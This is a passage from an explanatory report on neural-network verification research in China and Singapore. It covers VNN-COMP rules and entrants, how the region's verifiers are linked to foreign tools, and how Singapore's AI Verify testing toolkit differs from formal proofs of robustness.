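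The full test with success rates was much slower, so Pham and Sun ran it on six small networks. With sets of five images and a rate of 90 per cent, it cleared three networks for all ten classes and a fourth for nine. At 80 per cent, many cases reached their time limits of two to ten hours, and the test produced two working triggers for a network that nobody had attacked. Pham and Sun suggest that these are universal adversarial perturbations, single changes that happen to fool a network on most images.

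Such a check could show whether a repair has removed every trigger of the stated size, but it would need to scale much further. The traffic-sign network that CARE repaired has more than 100,000 neurons, and its 4 by 4 trigger is larger than the patches in these proofs.

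## Participation in VNN-COMP

For most tools from China and Singapore, including CARE, PatchPro and DeepSRGR, the developers ran their own comparisons and chose the rival tools, networks and time limits. In VNN-COMP, an annual competition held since 2020, the organisers run every tool on a common set of problems.

Researchers can take part in VNN-COMP by entering a tool, joining a team at another institution, or proposing a benchmark (a set of related verification problems). They can also use the competition's benchmarks in their papers without taking part. No ranked tool came from an institution in China or Singapore in the five editions from 2022 to 2026. A team led from the United States included a member from one Chinese university, and researchers at another helped propose a benchmark.

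### Rules and scoring

Every network comes in ONNX, a standard file format, and every property in VNN-LIB, a language based on the one SMT solvers use. The organisers run the tools on rented Amazon servers. Under the 2026 rules described by Ladner and colleagues, each team picks from a short list of equally priced servers. One has 64 virtual processors and no GPU, and another has 32 virtual processors and a GPU.

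A tool earns 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample, and nothing if it runs out of time or cannot decide. It loses 150 points for a wrong answer, so guessing raises its score only if more than 15 in 16 guesses are right. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix et al., 2022) describes a penalty of 100 points and a small bonus for speed, which later editions dropped.

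On each benchmark the best tool scores 100 and the others score proportionally, so a benchmark with 12 problems counts as much as one with 1,080. Tools do not have to attempt every benchmark. Since 2024, benchmarks with votes from fewer than half of the teams have gone into a separate extended track.

The VNN-COMP organisers usually do not know the right answers in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it. A false proof can therefore go unpenalised if nobody finds a counterexample.

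This check is sensitive to rounding. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) found in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the same input could violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another. They scored the 2025 tools twice, once strictly and once allowing an error of one millionth. The lenient rule accepted more counterexamples, which disproved more claims that a property held. SobolBox's wrong answers rose from 55 to 437, and NNV and nnenum swapped fifth and sixth place.

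### Who entered

The table shows the first three places in each year's main ranking and any institution in China or Singapore that the organisers list with a tool.

| Year | Ranked tools | First | Second | Third | China or Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 11 | α,β-CROWN | MN-BaB | VeriNet | none |
| 2023 | 7 | α,β-CROWN | Marabou | PyRAT | Sun Yat-sen University, in the winning team |
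| 2024 | 8 | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT | Marabou | none |
| 2025 | 7 | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | none |
| 2026 | 13 | α,β-CROWN | vibecheck | PyRAT | none |

Eight teams submitted tools in 2025, but one withdrew during the evaluation. The 46 places in these rankings went to 23 different tools, because several teams return every year. Most teams work at universities and research institutes in the United States and Europe. The Hebrew University of Jerusalem entered Marabou until 2024, and the University of Waterloo in Canada and the University of New South Wales in Australia each entered a tool, in 2022 and 2026 respectively.

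*The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) lists Sun Yat-sen University, in Guangzhou, only because Xiangru Zhong, one of the eight members of the α,β-CROWN team, was affiliated with it. The listing is not evidence that a verifier was built in Guangzhou. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) gives Zhong's affiliation as the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and no longer lists Sun Yat-sen. Zhong has been one of the team's two leaders since 2025.

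### A benchmark from Tsinghua and Carnegie Mellon

Researchers at a Chinese university helped propose one benchmark, cersyve. Its five proposers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing and Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and one of them, Yujie Yang, lists both affiliations. Another, Changliu Liu of Carnegie Mellon, co-wrote the competition's 2022 and 2023 reports, so the Tsinghua researchers had a direct link to the organisers.

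The problems in cersyve concern safety certificates for controlled systems, which are closely related to the barrier certificates that UniQQ computes. Each certificate is a neural network that marks some states as safe. A verifier must prove that every marked state respects the safety limits and that the system never moves from a marked state to an unmarked one. The barrier certificate x² − 0.5 from the section on controllers meets both conditions if the marked states are those where it is at most 0.

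According to Kaulen and colleagues, the proposers say this benchmark differs from most others because its input set is the whole state space instead of a small neighbourhood of one input. To fit the competition's format, the proposers combined the dynamics, safety limits, controller and certificate into a single network. The networks are small, with two to six inputs and 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. In 2026 the benchmark had only 12 problems, the fewest in the regular track, but at least half of the teams must have voted for it to be in that track.

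Ladner and colleagues list a second benchmark, cctsdb_yolo, in the extended track with 39 problems. Neither they nor Kaulen and colleagues name its proposers, so it cannot count as a Chinese contribution.

NARv, DeepInc, QEBVerif and PatchPro were all tested on the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which supply 186 problems in VNN-COMP. These networks come from the Reluplex study, published three years before the first VNN-COMP, so their use is only weak evidence of interest in the competition. The results also cannot be compared with the competition's rankings, because the organisers allow 116 seconds for each aircraft property, whereas the researchers in China and Singapore set their own time limits and chose their own networks and properties.

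### Possible reasons

The groups' reasons for not entering are a matter of conjecture, but the rules and results in the competition reports make some explanations more plausible than others.

VNN-COMP's rules exclude much of this work because it addresses different problems. A competing tool must decide whether a property holds and give a counterexample if it does not. BDD4BNN and NPAQ count failing inputs, and CARE and BIRDNN produce a repaired network, so none of them gives the required answer. Fairness verifiers were limited by the specification format. Ladner and colleagues explain that the first version of VNN-LIB could not express a property that applies one network to two inputs, as individual fairness requires. Version 2.0, released in 2026, can express such properties.

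Size is a bigger obstacle than format for quantized networks. Since 2023 the competition has included three binarized traffic-sign classifiers from the West University of Timișoara in Romania, with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters. BDD4BNN's largest networks had 200 hidden neurons, and the tool requires inputs of −1 or +1. Fu Song's group built QVIP and QEBVerif for networks with 4 to 10 bits per number, but none of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe uses such networks.

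A group could have proposed such a benchmark itself. James Ferlez of the University of California, Irvine, did this for an unusual type of network and entered FastBATLLNN, a verifier that handles only that type. But a tool that attempts one benchmark can score at most 100 points, which puts specialized verifiers at a disadvantage. FastBATLLNN came ninth of 11 in 2022 and last in 2023.

Tools such as BBReach and UniQQ verify a network together with the system it controls. They fit better in ARCH-COMP, a separate competition for such systems, so their absence from VNN-COMP is unsurprising.

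This explanation does not cover every tool. DeepCDCL solves the same problem as the competition's entrants, for ordinary ReLU networks, and it uses the same clause learning as NeuralSAT, which has entered every year since 2023. Min Zhang's group could also have found suitable problems, because the benchmarks have included sigmoid networks since at least 2023.

VNN-COMP's time limits alone would have been a serious problem for DeepSRGR. One benchmark, from the Technical University of Munich, uses classifiers with seven layers of 250 ReLUs and allows an average of 30 seconds per problem. DeepSRGR averaged two and a half hours on a digit classifier of about the same size. It also never reports a violation, and violations made up more than a third of the problems that α,β-CROWN solved in 2026. The limits and running times are documented, but the idea that they deterred the group from entering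 is conjecture.

The lack of a GPU is a weaker explanation. Marabou and PyRAT ran on servers without one and placed second and third in 2023, then third and second in 2024. In 2026, ten of the 13 tools ran on a server with a GPU, and the other three came 9th, 11th and 12th, so a prototype built for CPUs would now be at a disadvantage.

Entering VNN-COMP takes engineering work that publishing a paper does not. The tool has to read the standard formats, and its developers must supply scripts that install it, obtain any licences and run it without help. Before VNN-LIB 2.0, teams also had to write their own parsers for the property files. Sponsors pay for the servers. The remaining work may have deterred some teams, but this is conjecture, and some recent entries suggest that the work need not be large.

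Sarthak Das of the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, working alone, entered SobolBox in 2025 and 2026. It runs the network on evenly spread sample points, then uses optimisers to push the outputs towards their extremes. If it finds a violation, it returns the counterexample. If its estimated output range contains no violation, it reports that the property holds, although Das acknowledges that this is not a proof. SobolBox came last of seven in 2025 and 12th of 13 in 2026. The counterexample engine in SOCRATES also uses an optimiser to search for violations of a property, so Jun Sun's group in Singapore already had the core of a similar entry in 2020.

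Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered a deliberately minimal tool called SuperSimple in 2026. It runs a gradient attack and then computes CROWN bounds with an existing software library. It solved 1,551 of the 3,373 problems in the regular track and came ninth.

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built the verifier vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. Vibecheck scored 2,278.6 points and solved 3,108 problems, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, scored 2,344.0 and solved 3,164. The organisers recorded no wrong answers for vibecheck. The result shows how much programming work an expert can save, but a newcomer might not be able to do the same, since Bak had already written nnenum and helped to organise the competition for years.

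Small teams also risk a poor public result when they enter. David Shriver, who has no listed institution, entered Agate in 2026 while it was still in development. A late bug broke its counterexamples, and Agate finished last with a score of zero and 955 wrong or unsupported answers.

Publication incentives might explain why some researchers don't enter, but this is entirely conjecture. A researcher can publish a new method after comparing it with two or three tools, and an eighth place in a competition might make the method look worse than it is. Some teams clearly do both, since the developers of NeuralSAT cite 11 of their papers in their 2026 entry. Since 2025, entrants have also been able to publish short papers about their tools in the proceedings of the symposium that hosts the competition, but this option came too late to influence most of the tools from China and Singapore.

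### What a missing entry says about a tool

A tool's absence from VNN-COMP is weak evidence about its quality because strong tools are often absent. MN-BaB, from ETH Zurich, and VeriNet came second and third in 2022 and have not appeared in the rankings since. Marabou came third in 2024 and has been missing since. A tool may stop competing because a student graduates or the developers move on to other work.

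The competition would, however, have given the groups an outside check on soundness. In 2023, the α,β-CROWN team found that Marabou gave unsound answers on small vision transformers, a type of image classifier. Marabou passed these problems to the optimiser Gurobi, which Brix and colleagues report could return "infeasible", meaning that no counterexample exists, where counterexamples were expected. QVIP also relies on Gurobi's "infeasible" for its proofs, but its constraints are linear, unlike those in the transformers, so it may not have the same fault. Still, rival teams in the competition have a strong incentive to look for such errors, and QVIP's developers tested it against only one other verifier.

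The missing entries also leave the speed of these tools uncertain. For example, no published study compares DeepCDCL or DeepSRGR with the current top-ranked verifiers under competition conditions. In 2026 the organisers released their evaluation software, so anyone with a suitable server can now run a tool on the same problems under the same time limits without entering the competition.

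## Links with European, American and Israeli verifiers

Although no group in China or Singapore entered a tool in VNN-COMP, their work has four kinds of link with verifiers built elsewhere:

- Researchers can build on a published method. DeepSRGR starts from the analysis that ETH Zurich's DeepPoly performs and refines the result.
- They can reuse code. Guo and colleagues modified the programs of four existing verifiers to try the likeliest wrong class first, and then released the modified versions.
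- They can work with people abroad or move between groups. Xiaowei Huang of the University of Liverpool co-wrote the 2019 paper on symbolic propagation with researchers in Beijing and Changsha.
- They can use a foreign tool as a baseline, the point of comparison in an experiment. In the same 2019 paper, Yang and colleagues compared their bounds with those of Planet.

NARv, a tool from Shenzhen and Shanghai that shrinks networks, extends a neuron-merging method that Guy Katz of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem helped to develop. It also runs Marabou, the verifier from Katz's group, and uses the older merging tool as a baseline, but Katz is not a co-author of the NARv paper. He did co-write the BBReach paper with Min Zhang's group in Shanghai, although BBReach doesn't need a solver like Marabou.

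### Methods built on DeepPoly

DeepPoly is the foreign method these groups have used most. Between 2020 and 2024, researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and Singapore used it in at least six tools. SOCRATES includes it as an engine, and DeepSRGR and DeepInc run it again with tighter ranges. PatchPro trains patches against its bounds, Pham and Sun used it to rule out backdoors, and QEBVerif extends it to quantized networks.

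DeepSRGR also uses Planet's relaxation of the ReLU function. Planet keeps both possible linear lower bounds for an unstable ReLU, whereas DeepPoly keeps only one, so Planet's region is smaller. Yang and colleagues used Planet's relaxation in their linear programs and DeepPoly's for the analysis between those programs.

QEBVerif needed new rules because a quantized neuron rounds its value and cannot exceed an upper limit. Zhang and colleagues handle rounding by moving the lower bounding line down by 0.5 and the upper one up by 0.5. For the limit, they adapted DeepPoly's smaller-area rule for the ReLU. Suppose the limit is 15 and the incoming value v lies between 11 and 17. The output equals v up to 15 and then stays at 15. The lower line joins the end points (11, 11) and (17, 15). The upper line can be either v, which leaves an area of 6 between the lines, or the constant 15, which leaves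 an area of 12, so the rule selects v.

### Reused and rewritten code

The four modified verifiers from Guo and colleagues are the clearest example of shared code. The researchers cited a survey for their assumption that the original verifiers were sound. Any bug in an original verifier would also affect its modified version. Similarly, in the SoundnessBench experiment, a fault in one shared library led both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to certify networks wrongly.

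For DeepSRGR, Yang and colleagues reimplemented DeepPoly's rules for ReLU and linear layers in Python and used a free linear programming solver. This avoided inheriting bugs from ETH Zurich's implementation of DeepPoly, but their version ignores rounding errors, which ETH Zurich's accounts for.

A platform can include an algorithm without reusing the original program. SOCRATES includes DeepPoly, but Pham and colleagues probably reimplemented its rules, since they wrote the whole platform in about 2,400 lines of Python and list only general libraries for tasks such as numerical computing and plotting. PRODeep, the platform by Li and colleagues, may also contain reimplemented algorithms.

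A shared solver is also weak evidence of a link. QVIP and QEBVerif both rely on the commercial optimiser Gurobi, but so do α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, according to the list of 2026 entrants by Ladner and colleagues. Gurobi is a general-purpose optimiser, so groups that build verifiers can use it without any exchange between them.

### Collaborations and moves

Many of the personal links are with Britain, although the most widely used methods came from Switzerland, the United States and Israel. Huang also co-wrote the PRODeep paper with Holger Hermanns of Saarland University in Germany. Other British co-authors worked on DeepCDCL (Liverpool), DeepPAC (Belfast), BDD4BNN (Surrey) and QVIP (Birkbeck in London).

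These collaborations did not necessarily introduce a British method. Before the 2019 paper, Huang had helped develop a verifier that searches a network layer by layer. Yang and colleagues mention that approach but build instead on symbolic intervals, a method developed at Columbia University.

Đorđe Žikelić developed an SMT verifier for quantized networks with Henzinger and Lechner at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria, and later joined Singapore Management University. Before Žikelić arrived, Jun Sun, who also works there, had co-written the QVIP paper, which uses this verifier as its baseline.

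The α,β-CROWN team's one documented link with a Chinese university is Xiangru Zhong's affiliation with Sun Yat-sen University in 2023. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues list all nine team members under the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Other members may have studied in China, which a list of current affiliations would not show.

### Which verifiers served as baselines

The table lists papers that used a foreign verifier or its published method in their experiments. The last column shows whether the baseline was current when the paper appeared.

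| Work | Year | Foreign baseline | Was it current? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic propagation | 2019 | Planet, zonotopes from AI² | Partly. CROWN and DeepPoly had appeared one to three months earlier |
| DeepSRGR | 2020 | DeepPoly | Yes, but a refined version from the same laboratory was missing |
| PROVERO | 2020 | ERAN | Yes |
| Eager falsification | 2021 | MIPVerify, Neurify, DeepZ, DeepPoly | Mostly. They were two to four years old |
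| NeWise | 2022 | VeriNet's linear bounds | Partly. The complete tool was missing |
| QVIP | 2022 | Austrian SMT verifier | Yes, it was the direct predecessor |
| BBReach | 2022 | Polar, Verisig 2.0 | Yes |
| QEBVerif | 2022 | DeepPoly with the Austrian interval analysis | No existing tool solved the problem |
| DeepInc | 2023 | Marabou | Yes, but α,β-CROWN was missing |
| DeepCDCL | 2024 | Marabou | Yes, but α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT were missing |

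SOCRATES is not in the table because Pham and colleagues compared the tools' features, not their speed. Their comparison still helps to assess DeepSRGR's baseline, because in July 2020 they listed RefinePoly among the leading verifiers. Researchers at ETH Zurich had published RefinePoly in 2019 to overcome the limits of bounding one neuron at a time. Jun Sun co-wrote both the SOCRATES and DeepSRGR papers, so the DeepSRGR team had reason to know of RefinePoly. DeepSRGR and RefinePoly both refine DeepPoly, and comparing them would have shown which refinement gains more for the time it takes.

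Comparing a tool only with the method it extends is still useful for measuring what the extension adds, so unmodified DeepPoly is the right control for a refinement of DeepPoly. Guo and colleagues likewise ran each verifier with and without their change, so other differences between programs could not explain the speed-up. But these experiments don't show how the improved tool compares with the best alternative, which someone choosing a verifier needs to know. For DeepInc and DeepCDCL the obvious alternative was α,β-CROWN, which had won VNN-COMP in 2022, before either paper appeared.

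Zhang and colleagues had to build a baseline for QEBVerif by using DeepPoly on the original network and the Austrian interval analysis on the quantized one. For each size of input change, they then tried to prove 25 limits on the quantization error of an aircraft network. The next table gives the number proved at the smallest change without an optimiser.

| Bits | Assembled baseline | QEBVerif with intervals | QEBVerif with linear expressions |
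|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

The version with linear expressions was much better at 8 and 10 bits but proved nothing at 4 bits, where the baseline proved 15 limits. The version with intervals never proved more than the baseline on this network, even with larger input changes, but it did better on the digit classifiers. With one hidden layer of 100 neurons and 6 bits, for example, it proved 115 of 150 limits and the baseline proved 66. The assembled baseline was therefore competitive in some settings, although nobody had designed it for this task.

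### Influence abroad

The clearest case of influence in the other direction is ACT, a verifier by Guanqin Zhang and Yulei Sui at the University of New South Wales in Australia, which came tenth of 13 in VNN-COMP 2026. Zhang and Sui name "eager falsification" as one of four sources, "among others", for the design of its search, in a description of the tool reproduced by Ladner and colleagues. Judging by the matching title, this appears to be the paper by Guo and colleagues.

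The idea was easy for others to adopt because it works with any verifier that can check one wrong class at a time. It also fits the competition's format, which already lists the wrong classes in a robustness problem as separate alternatives. ACT attempted 14 benchmarks, but its ranking does not show how much this idea contributed, because the search also uses random optimisation and tree search.

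α,β-CROWN, the current leading verifier, shows no comparable influence from research in China and Singapore. Its team describes the tool as the product of its own series of papers, from CROWN to recent work on cutting planes. The tight sigmoid bounds from NeWise and DualApp would fit naturally into such a verifier, but the team does not list them among its methods.

QVIP and NPAQ are harder to judge by this standard because the competition does not include the problems they solve. Their influence would have to appear in later tools for quantized networks or for counting, and the documented examples come from the same region. BDD4BNN, from Shanghai, used NPAQ as its baseline, and QVIP's developers later built QEBVerif. Citations in foreign papers would be weaker evidence, because researchers often cite a tool as related work without using its method, code or results.

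### Is there a separate lineage?

Chinese or Singaporean verification research would form a separate lineage only if its groups took most of their methods, code and test problems from one another. The case for a separate lineage would be weaker if the groups relied mainly on foreign verifiers, or if the links between them depended on a few people who worked in more than one group.

SOCRATES includes DeepSRGR, which is a clear example of a method passing from China to Singapore. But Jun Sun worked on both papers, so this is weak evidence of wider exchange. DeepSRGR itself starts from DeepPoly, which was developed in Zurich and is largely the method the two countries share for proofs about ordinary ReLU networks.

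Groups shared code internally more than with each other. Jun Sun's group built its fairness verifier and CARE on SOCRATES, and the Institute of Software used PRODeep to implement DeepSymbol. In 2020 the two groups built separate platforms for combining verifiers, although some of their members worked together on DeepSRGR that year. File formats also separated SOCRATES from tools built elsewhere. Pham and colleagues considered ONNX, which VNN-COMP adopted in 2021, but designed their own format because ONNX lacked features they needed for analysis.

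The test problems are the strongest evidence that verification research in China and Singapore did not develop independently of work elsewhere. Of the 74 networks that Pham and colleagues list in the SOCRATES collection, 45 came from the Reluplex study and 21 from ETH Zurich's papers. In 2019, Yang and colleagues tested their bounds on the Reluplex study's five aircraft inputs and five distances, which range from 0.01 to 0.1. QEBVerif's tests on the aircraft networks also use five inputs from an earlier study, with distances of 3, 6, 13, 19 and 26 integer steps, which are the Reluplex distances multiplied by 256 and rounded. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai worked on the same problems because both had taken them from Katz and his colleagues.

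The case for a lineage is better in quantitative verification and repair, where researchers in one country responded directly to work in the other with new algorithms. BDD4BNN's developers compared it with NPAQ, and DeepPAC's developers compared it with PROVERO. The teams behind BIRDNN and PatchPro both measured their repairs against CARE. The groups shared a set of questions, but this was not enough to form a separate school of methods. The questions were not exclusive to the region either, since PatchPro's developers also compared it with the foreign repair tools PRDNN and ART.

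## Singapore's AI Verify and the difference between a test and a proof

None of the verifiers described so far is part of AI Verify, Singapore's government-initiated framework and software toolkit for testing AI systems. The toolkit runs a company's model on selected inputs, and the company answers questions about how it manages the model. Neither step proves anything about the model's behavior on other inputs.

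### From a trial version to outside testers

Two government bodies, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the Personal Data Protection Commission, launched AI Verify as a trial version in May 2022 after consulting companies such as DBS Bank, Google and Singapore Airlines. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, the software became open source in June 2023. The foundation, a subsidiary of IMDA, now maintains it.

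Much of the framework consists of process checks, which cover whether a company has taken a certain step and what evidence it has. One check, for example, is whether the company has an in-house policy on communicating with consumers, and the policy document is the evidence. There are 106 checks under 11 principles, including 17 for safety, ten for robustness and one for explainability. The toolkit's documentation gives a total of 85, possibly because the foundation extended the framework to generative AI in May 2025 while the toolkit still covers older kinds of model. A completed check shows an auditor that a procedure exists, but does not measure how the model behaves.

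The technical tests do measure the model, and they cover models that use tables or images to classify or to predict a number. The current generation of the toolkit, version 2.0, dates from April 2025, according to the *aiverify-environment-corruptions* entry in piwheels, an index of Python software. That version added Veritas, a set of fairness tests for financial institutions, and better support for image models.

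For chatbots and other applications of language models, the foundation launched a separate tool, Project Moonshot, in May 2024. Its benchmarks test an application with fixed questions, such as whether a statement about a Singaporean rice dish is true. The core benchmarks cover false statements, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and prompts written to defeat the safeguards.

IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation have also brought in outside testers. The foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* dates the Global AI Assurance Pilot to early 2025, with testing in March and April. Its successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, followed in July 2025 and appears to be permanent. It matches companies that use generative AI with specialist testers. Regulators may observe, but the foundation does not expect them to offer regulatory certainty, so a company cannot treat a completed test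 as official approval. The foundation also accredits testing firms for 12 months at a time. The accreditation covers a firm's competence but not any changes after the assessment.

### What the technical tests report

The AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features* describes tests for three of the 11 principles:

| Principle | Test | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Classification metrics | how error rates differ between groups |
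| Fairness | Regression metrics | how resources such as loans or medical help are divided between groups |
| Fairness | Veritas | the trade-off between performance and fairness at different decision thresholds |
| Explainability | Accumulated local effects | how predictions change as one feature changes in small steps |
| Explainability | Partial dependence plot | the average prediction for each value of a feature |
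| Explainability | SHAP | how much each feature contributes to the predictions |
| Robustness | Robustness Toolbox | accuracy on the original data and on data altered by an attack |
| Robustness | Image Corruption Toolbox | accuracy at five levels of each kind of image damage |

Calculating the classification metrics requires the correct answer for every record, whereas the acceptance rates in the section on fairness require only the model's decisions. The false negative rate, for example, is the share of people the model rejected among those it should have accepted. The toolkit lists eight such rates, which form four pairs that each add up to 1, so one rate in each pair determines the other.

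A model can look fair by some of these rates and unfair by others. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women would repay a loan. In both groups, a lender accepts 90 per cent of those who would repay and 10 per cent of those who would not, so the false negative and false positive rates are equal. But 4 of the 58 men it accepts default (6.9 per cent), compared with 6 of the 42 women (14.3 per cent). The toolkit can report all these figures, but people have to decide which ones matter. The AI Verify Foundation states in the project's introductory notes that AI Verify does not define ethical standards.

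Results from the AI Verify Foundation's Robustness Toolbox are harder to interpret. The toolbox uses the boundary attack, which adds enough noise to an input to make the model misclassify it, then removes as much noise as it can while the input stays misclassified. Every successful attack therefore ends with a wrong answer, so accuracy on the altered data should be close to zero for robust and fragile models alike, unless the attack often fails. The amount of noise that remained would be the informative number, but *Robustness Toolbox* specifies only accuracy on the original and altered data, the number of altered samples and the number of failed attempts as outputs. The foundation also advises caution with tabular data, because it has not tested the method well on it.

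### One classifier, tested and proved

The AI Verify Foundation's *Image Corruption Toolbox* makes a better comparison with a proof, because its results depend on how much damage a classifier can withstand. It applies 19 kinds of damage: three of noise, six of blur, seven digital changes such as brightness or tilt, and three of weather (rain, fog and snow). Each kind has five levels of severity, so the toolbox makes 95 altered copies of every test image. For 10,000 images, that means 950,000 runs of the network, which is feasible for most classifiers. The toolbox then draws a line chart of accuracy against severity for each kind of damage.

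The classifier from the section on sampling is an example of how such a test can differ from a local robustness proof. It switches its decision when the changes to its 784 input pixels total more than 100 units.

| Change to the image | Sum of the changes | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise of up to 0.5 on each pixel | usually between −16 and 16 | the same |
| Every pixel brighter by 0.1 | 78.4 | the same |
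| Every pixel brighter by 0.15 | 117.6 | different |
| Any change of up to 0.12 on each pixel | at most 94.1 | the same, by proof |

A tester who tried only noise of up to 0.5 would find no failures. The proof rules out every attack of up to 0.12, including patterns that no tester would think of, but does not cover brightening by 0.15 or noise of 0.5. The noise test and the proof are both correct, but a user who relied on either alone would miss something.

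The gap is wider for weather and tilt. DeepSRGR's proofs for digit classifiers covered changes of only a few hundredths of the brightness scale. Visible fog changes many pixels by more than that, and a tilt of a few degrees can turn a white pixel at the edge of a stroke black, so such proofs do not cover these changes. A verifier could analyse fog or rotation directly if someone wrote a formula for it, but the proof would then cover only fog or rotation that fits the formula.

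Both methods may report a percentage, so their results are easy to confuse. Eclipse Aidge's *Robustness Verification and the effect of Post Training Quantization*, a tutorial for an open-source software platform, compares an ordinary network with one trained for robustness. For 95 per cent of the test inputs, the verifier proved that no change of up to 4/256 would alter the robust network's decision. It proved this for none of the inputs on the ordinary network. A 95 per cent accuracy in a fog test would instead mean that the network classified 95 of every 100 foggy copies correctly. The tutorial explains that the zero for the ordinary network means only that the verifier found no proofs.

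The corruption test compares the network's answers with the true labels, while a local robustness proof shows only that the answer does not change. A network can therefore be provably robust around an image that it misclassifies.

Tests can still uncover serious faults that a model's accuracy score doesn't reveal. *Robustness Testing of AI Systems* describes how engineers at AI Singapore, a national research programme, tested a model that recognises activities from the positions of people's joints. They used DeepHunter, a tool from Nanyang Technological University that repeatedly alters inputs to trigger new behaviour in the network. The only alteration they used was mirroring the pose. The tool found 2,193 failures in 5,000 rounds. After the engineers retrained the model with extra data, it found 94, although accuracy on the ordinary test set fell slightly, from 65.3 to 64.3 per cent. The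 engineers point out that a fuller assessment would need more kinds of alteration.

### No formal verifier in the toolkit

AI Verify does not include a formal verifier. Of the 13 software packages the AI Verify Foundation had published by June 2026, three test fairness, three explain predictions, five test robustness, and the other two are the shared test engine and Project Moonshot. The toolkit's feature documentation, as of December 2025, also lists no verifier. The pages on its robustness tests do not cite the verification papers from Singapore, although the National University of Singapore alone has produced several verifiers, including ARENA, which refines abstractions much as DeepSRGR does.

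AI Verify's design does not rule out adding a verifier, since users can install third-party plugins, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Introduction*. The toolkit's own tests treat the model as a black box, as does PROVERO, the sampling method from NUS. A verifier such as DeepPoly needs the model's weights, which a company supplies if it uploads its model file but not if it connects the toolkit to a remote model.

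Commercial software can offer both tests and proofs. MathWorks' *AI Verification* describes a library that searches for adversarial examples and, through an add-on, runs α,β-CROWN on networks in two common formats.

### Public money for robustness and verification

Singapore's government has funded verification research, but its most prominent robustness programme set a target that a test can measure. AI Singapore organised the Robust AI Grand Challenge with the defence ministry and DSO National Laboratories, a defence research organisation. The target is for vision systems in autonomous vehicles to recover at least 80 per cent of their original accuracy after physical attacks, so a system that was 90 per cent accurate would need to reach 72 per cent. This is a sensible engineering goal, but meeting it does not limit what an untried attack could do.

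Seven teams applied, and AI Singapore announced three winners in July 2023, each receiving up to S$4 million over three years. AI Singapore's *S$20M research funding to address challenges* (2023) describes one project that keeps changing the defence so that attackers cannot study it, another that adjusts the network while it runs, and a third that generates realistic road scenes to develop attacks and defences. None of the descriptions mentions formal verification.

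The third project, which NTU's Yang Liu heads, does have a link to verification. A*STAR's *Grant Awards* lists Jin Song Dong of NUS among the project's leaders, and Dong co-wrote the 2025 preprint on verifying quantized networks against flipped bits. This does not show that the grant paid for that work. The direct evidence of funding is the National Research Foundation's support for the controller verifiers BBReach and UniQQ.

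### Verification in the Singapore Consensus

Verification researchers have also advised on policy through the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities that grew out of a conference in April 2025. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a notice from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, calls it a living document. Luke Ong of NTU sat on the planning committee, and Đorđe Žikelić of Singapore Management University took part, as did staff of IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation. Jun Sun joined the contributors to the 2026 edition. The contributors gave their personal views, so their participation is evidence that researchers and officials were in contact, but not that they had a shared programme.

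*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) uses "verification" in a wider sense than formal methods does. The term covers any "qualitative or quantitative justifications or guarantees" that a system meets its specification. This includes attacks on a model and studies of its inner workings, and it would also include AI Verify's robustness tests. Formal verification is a special case that gives a complete guarantee under stated assumptions.

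Tegmark and colleagues see a possible role for numerical limits on risk like those for jet engines and nuclear reactors, but conclude that current methods cannot give strong assurances about the most advanced AI systems. The formal proofs they have in mind are about AI-written code, the software around a model and the measures that contain it. These are ordinary programs, and methods for analyzing them are much more advanced than those for neural networks.

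A year later, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) still described such methods as neither common nor practical for frontier systems. It listed research on building systems from small verified parts and on turning what a network has learned into code. Both editions are mainly about general-purpose AI, so their judgement does not apply to a small credit model or a collision-avoidance network, which verifiers can already handle.

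### Tests for every model, proofs for some

The best argument for AI Verify's approach is that a national framework has to work for any company's model, which may be a logistic regression, a large image classifier or a model on somebody else's server. A corruption test needs only test data and the model's outputs. A proof needs a network of a supported type and size, and a property that can be stated mathematically. For a chatbot, the second requirement is as hard to meet as the first, because nobody has a formula for a misleading answer. A framework that accepted only proofs would exclude most of the systems companies use.

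Critics can reply that customers may read a passed test as a guarantee. The AI Verify Foundation warns in its notes that AI Verify does not guarantee that a tested system is safe or free of bias. Its leaflet, *AI Verify Primer* (2023), is less careful and advertises that the toolkit "verifies claimed performance of AI systems". Buyers who see the leaflet or the name on a report but never read the notes could misunderstand the result, though this is not evidence that they do.

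The argument from generality explains why tests must be available for every model, but it is a weaker reason for leaving out proofs, because an optional verifier would not exclude anyone. A bank with a small credit network, for example, could run a verifier like Fairify alongside the toolkit's fairness metrics.
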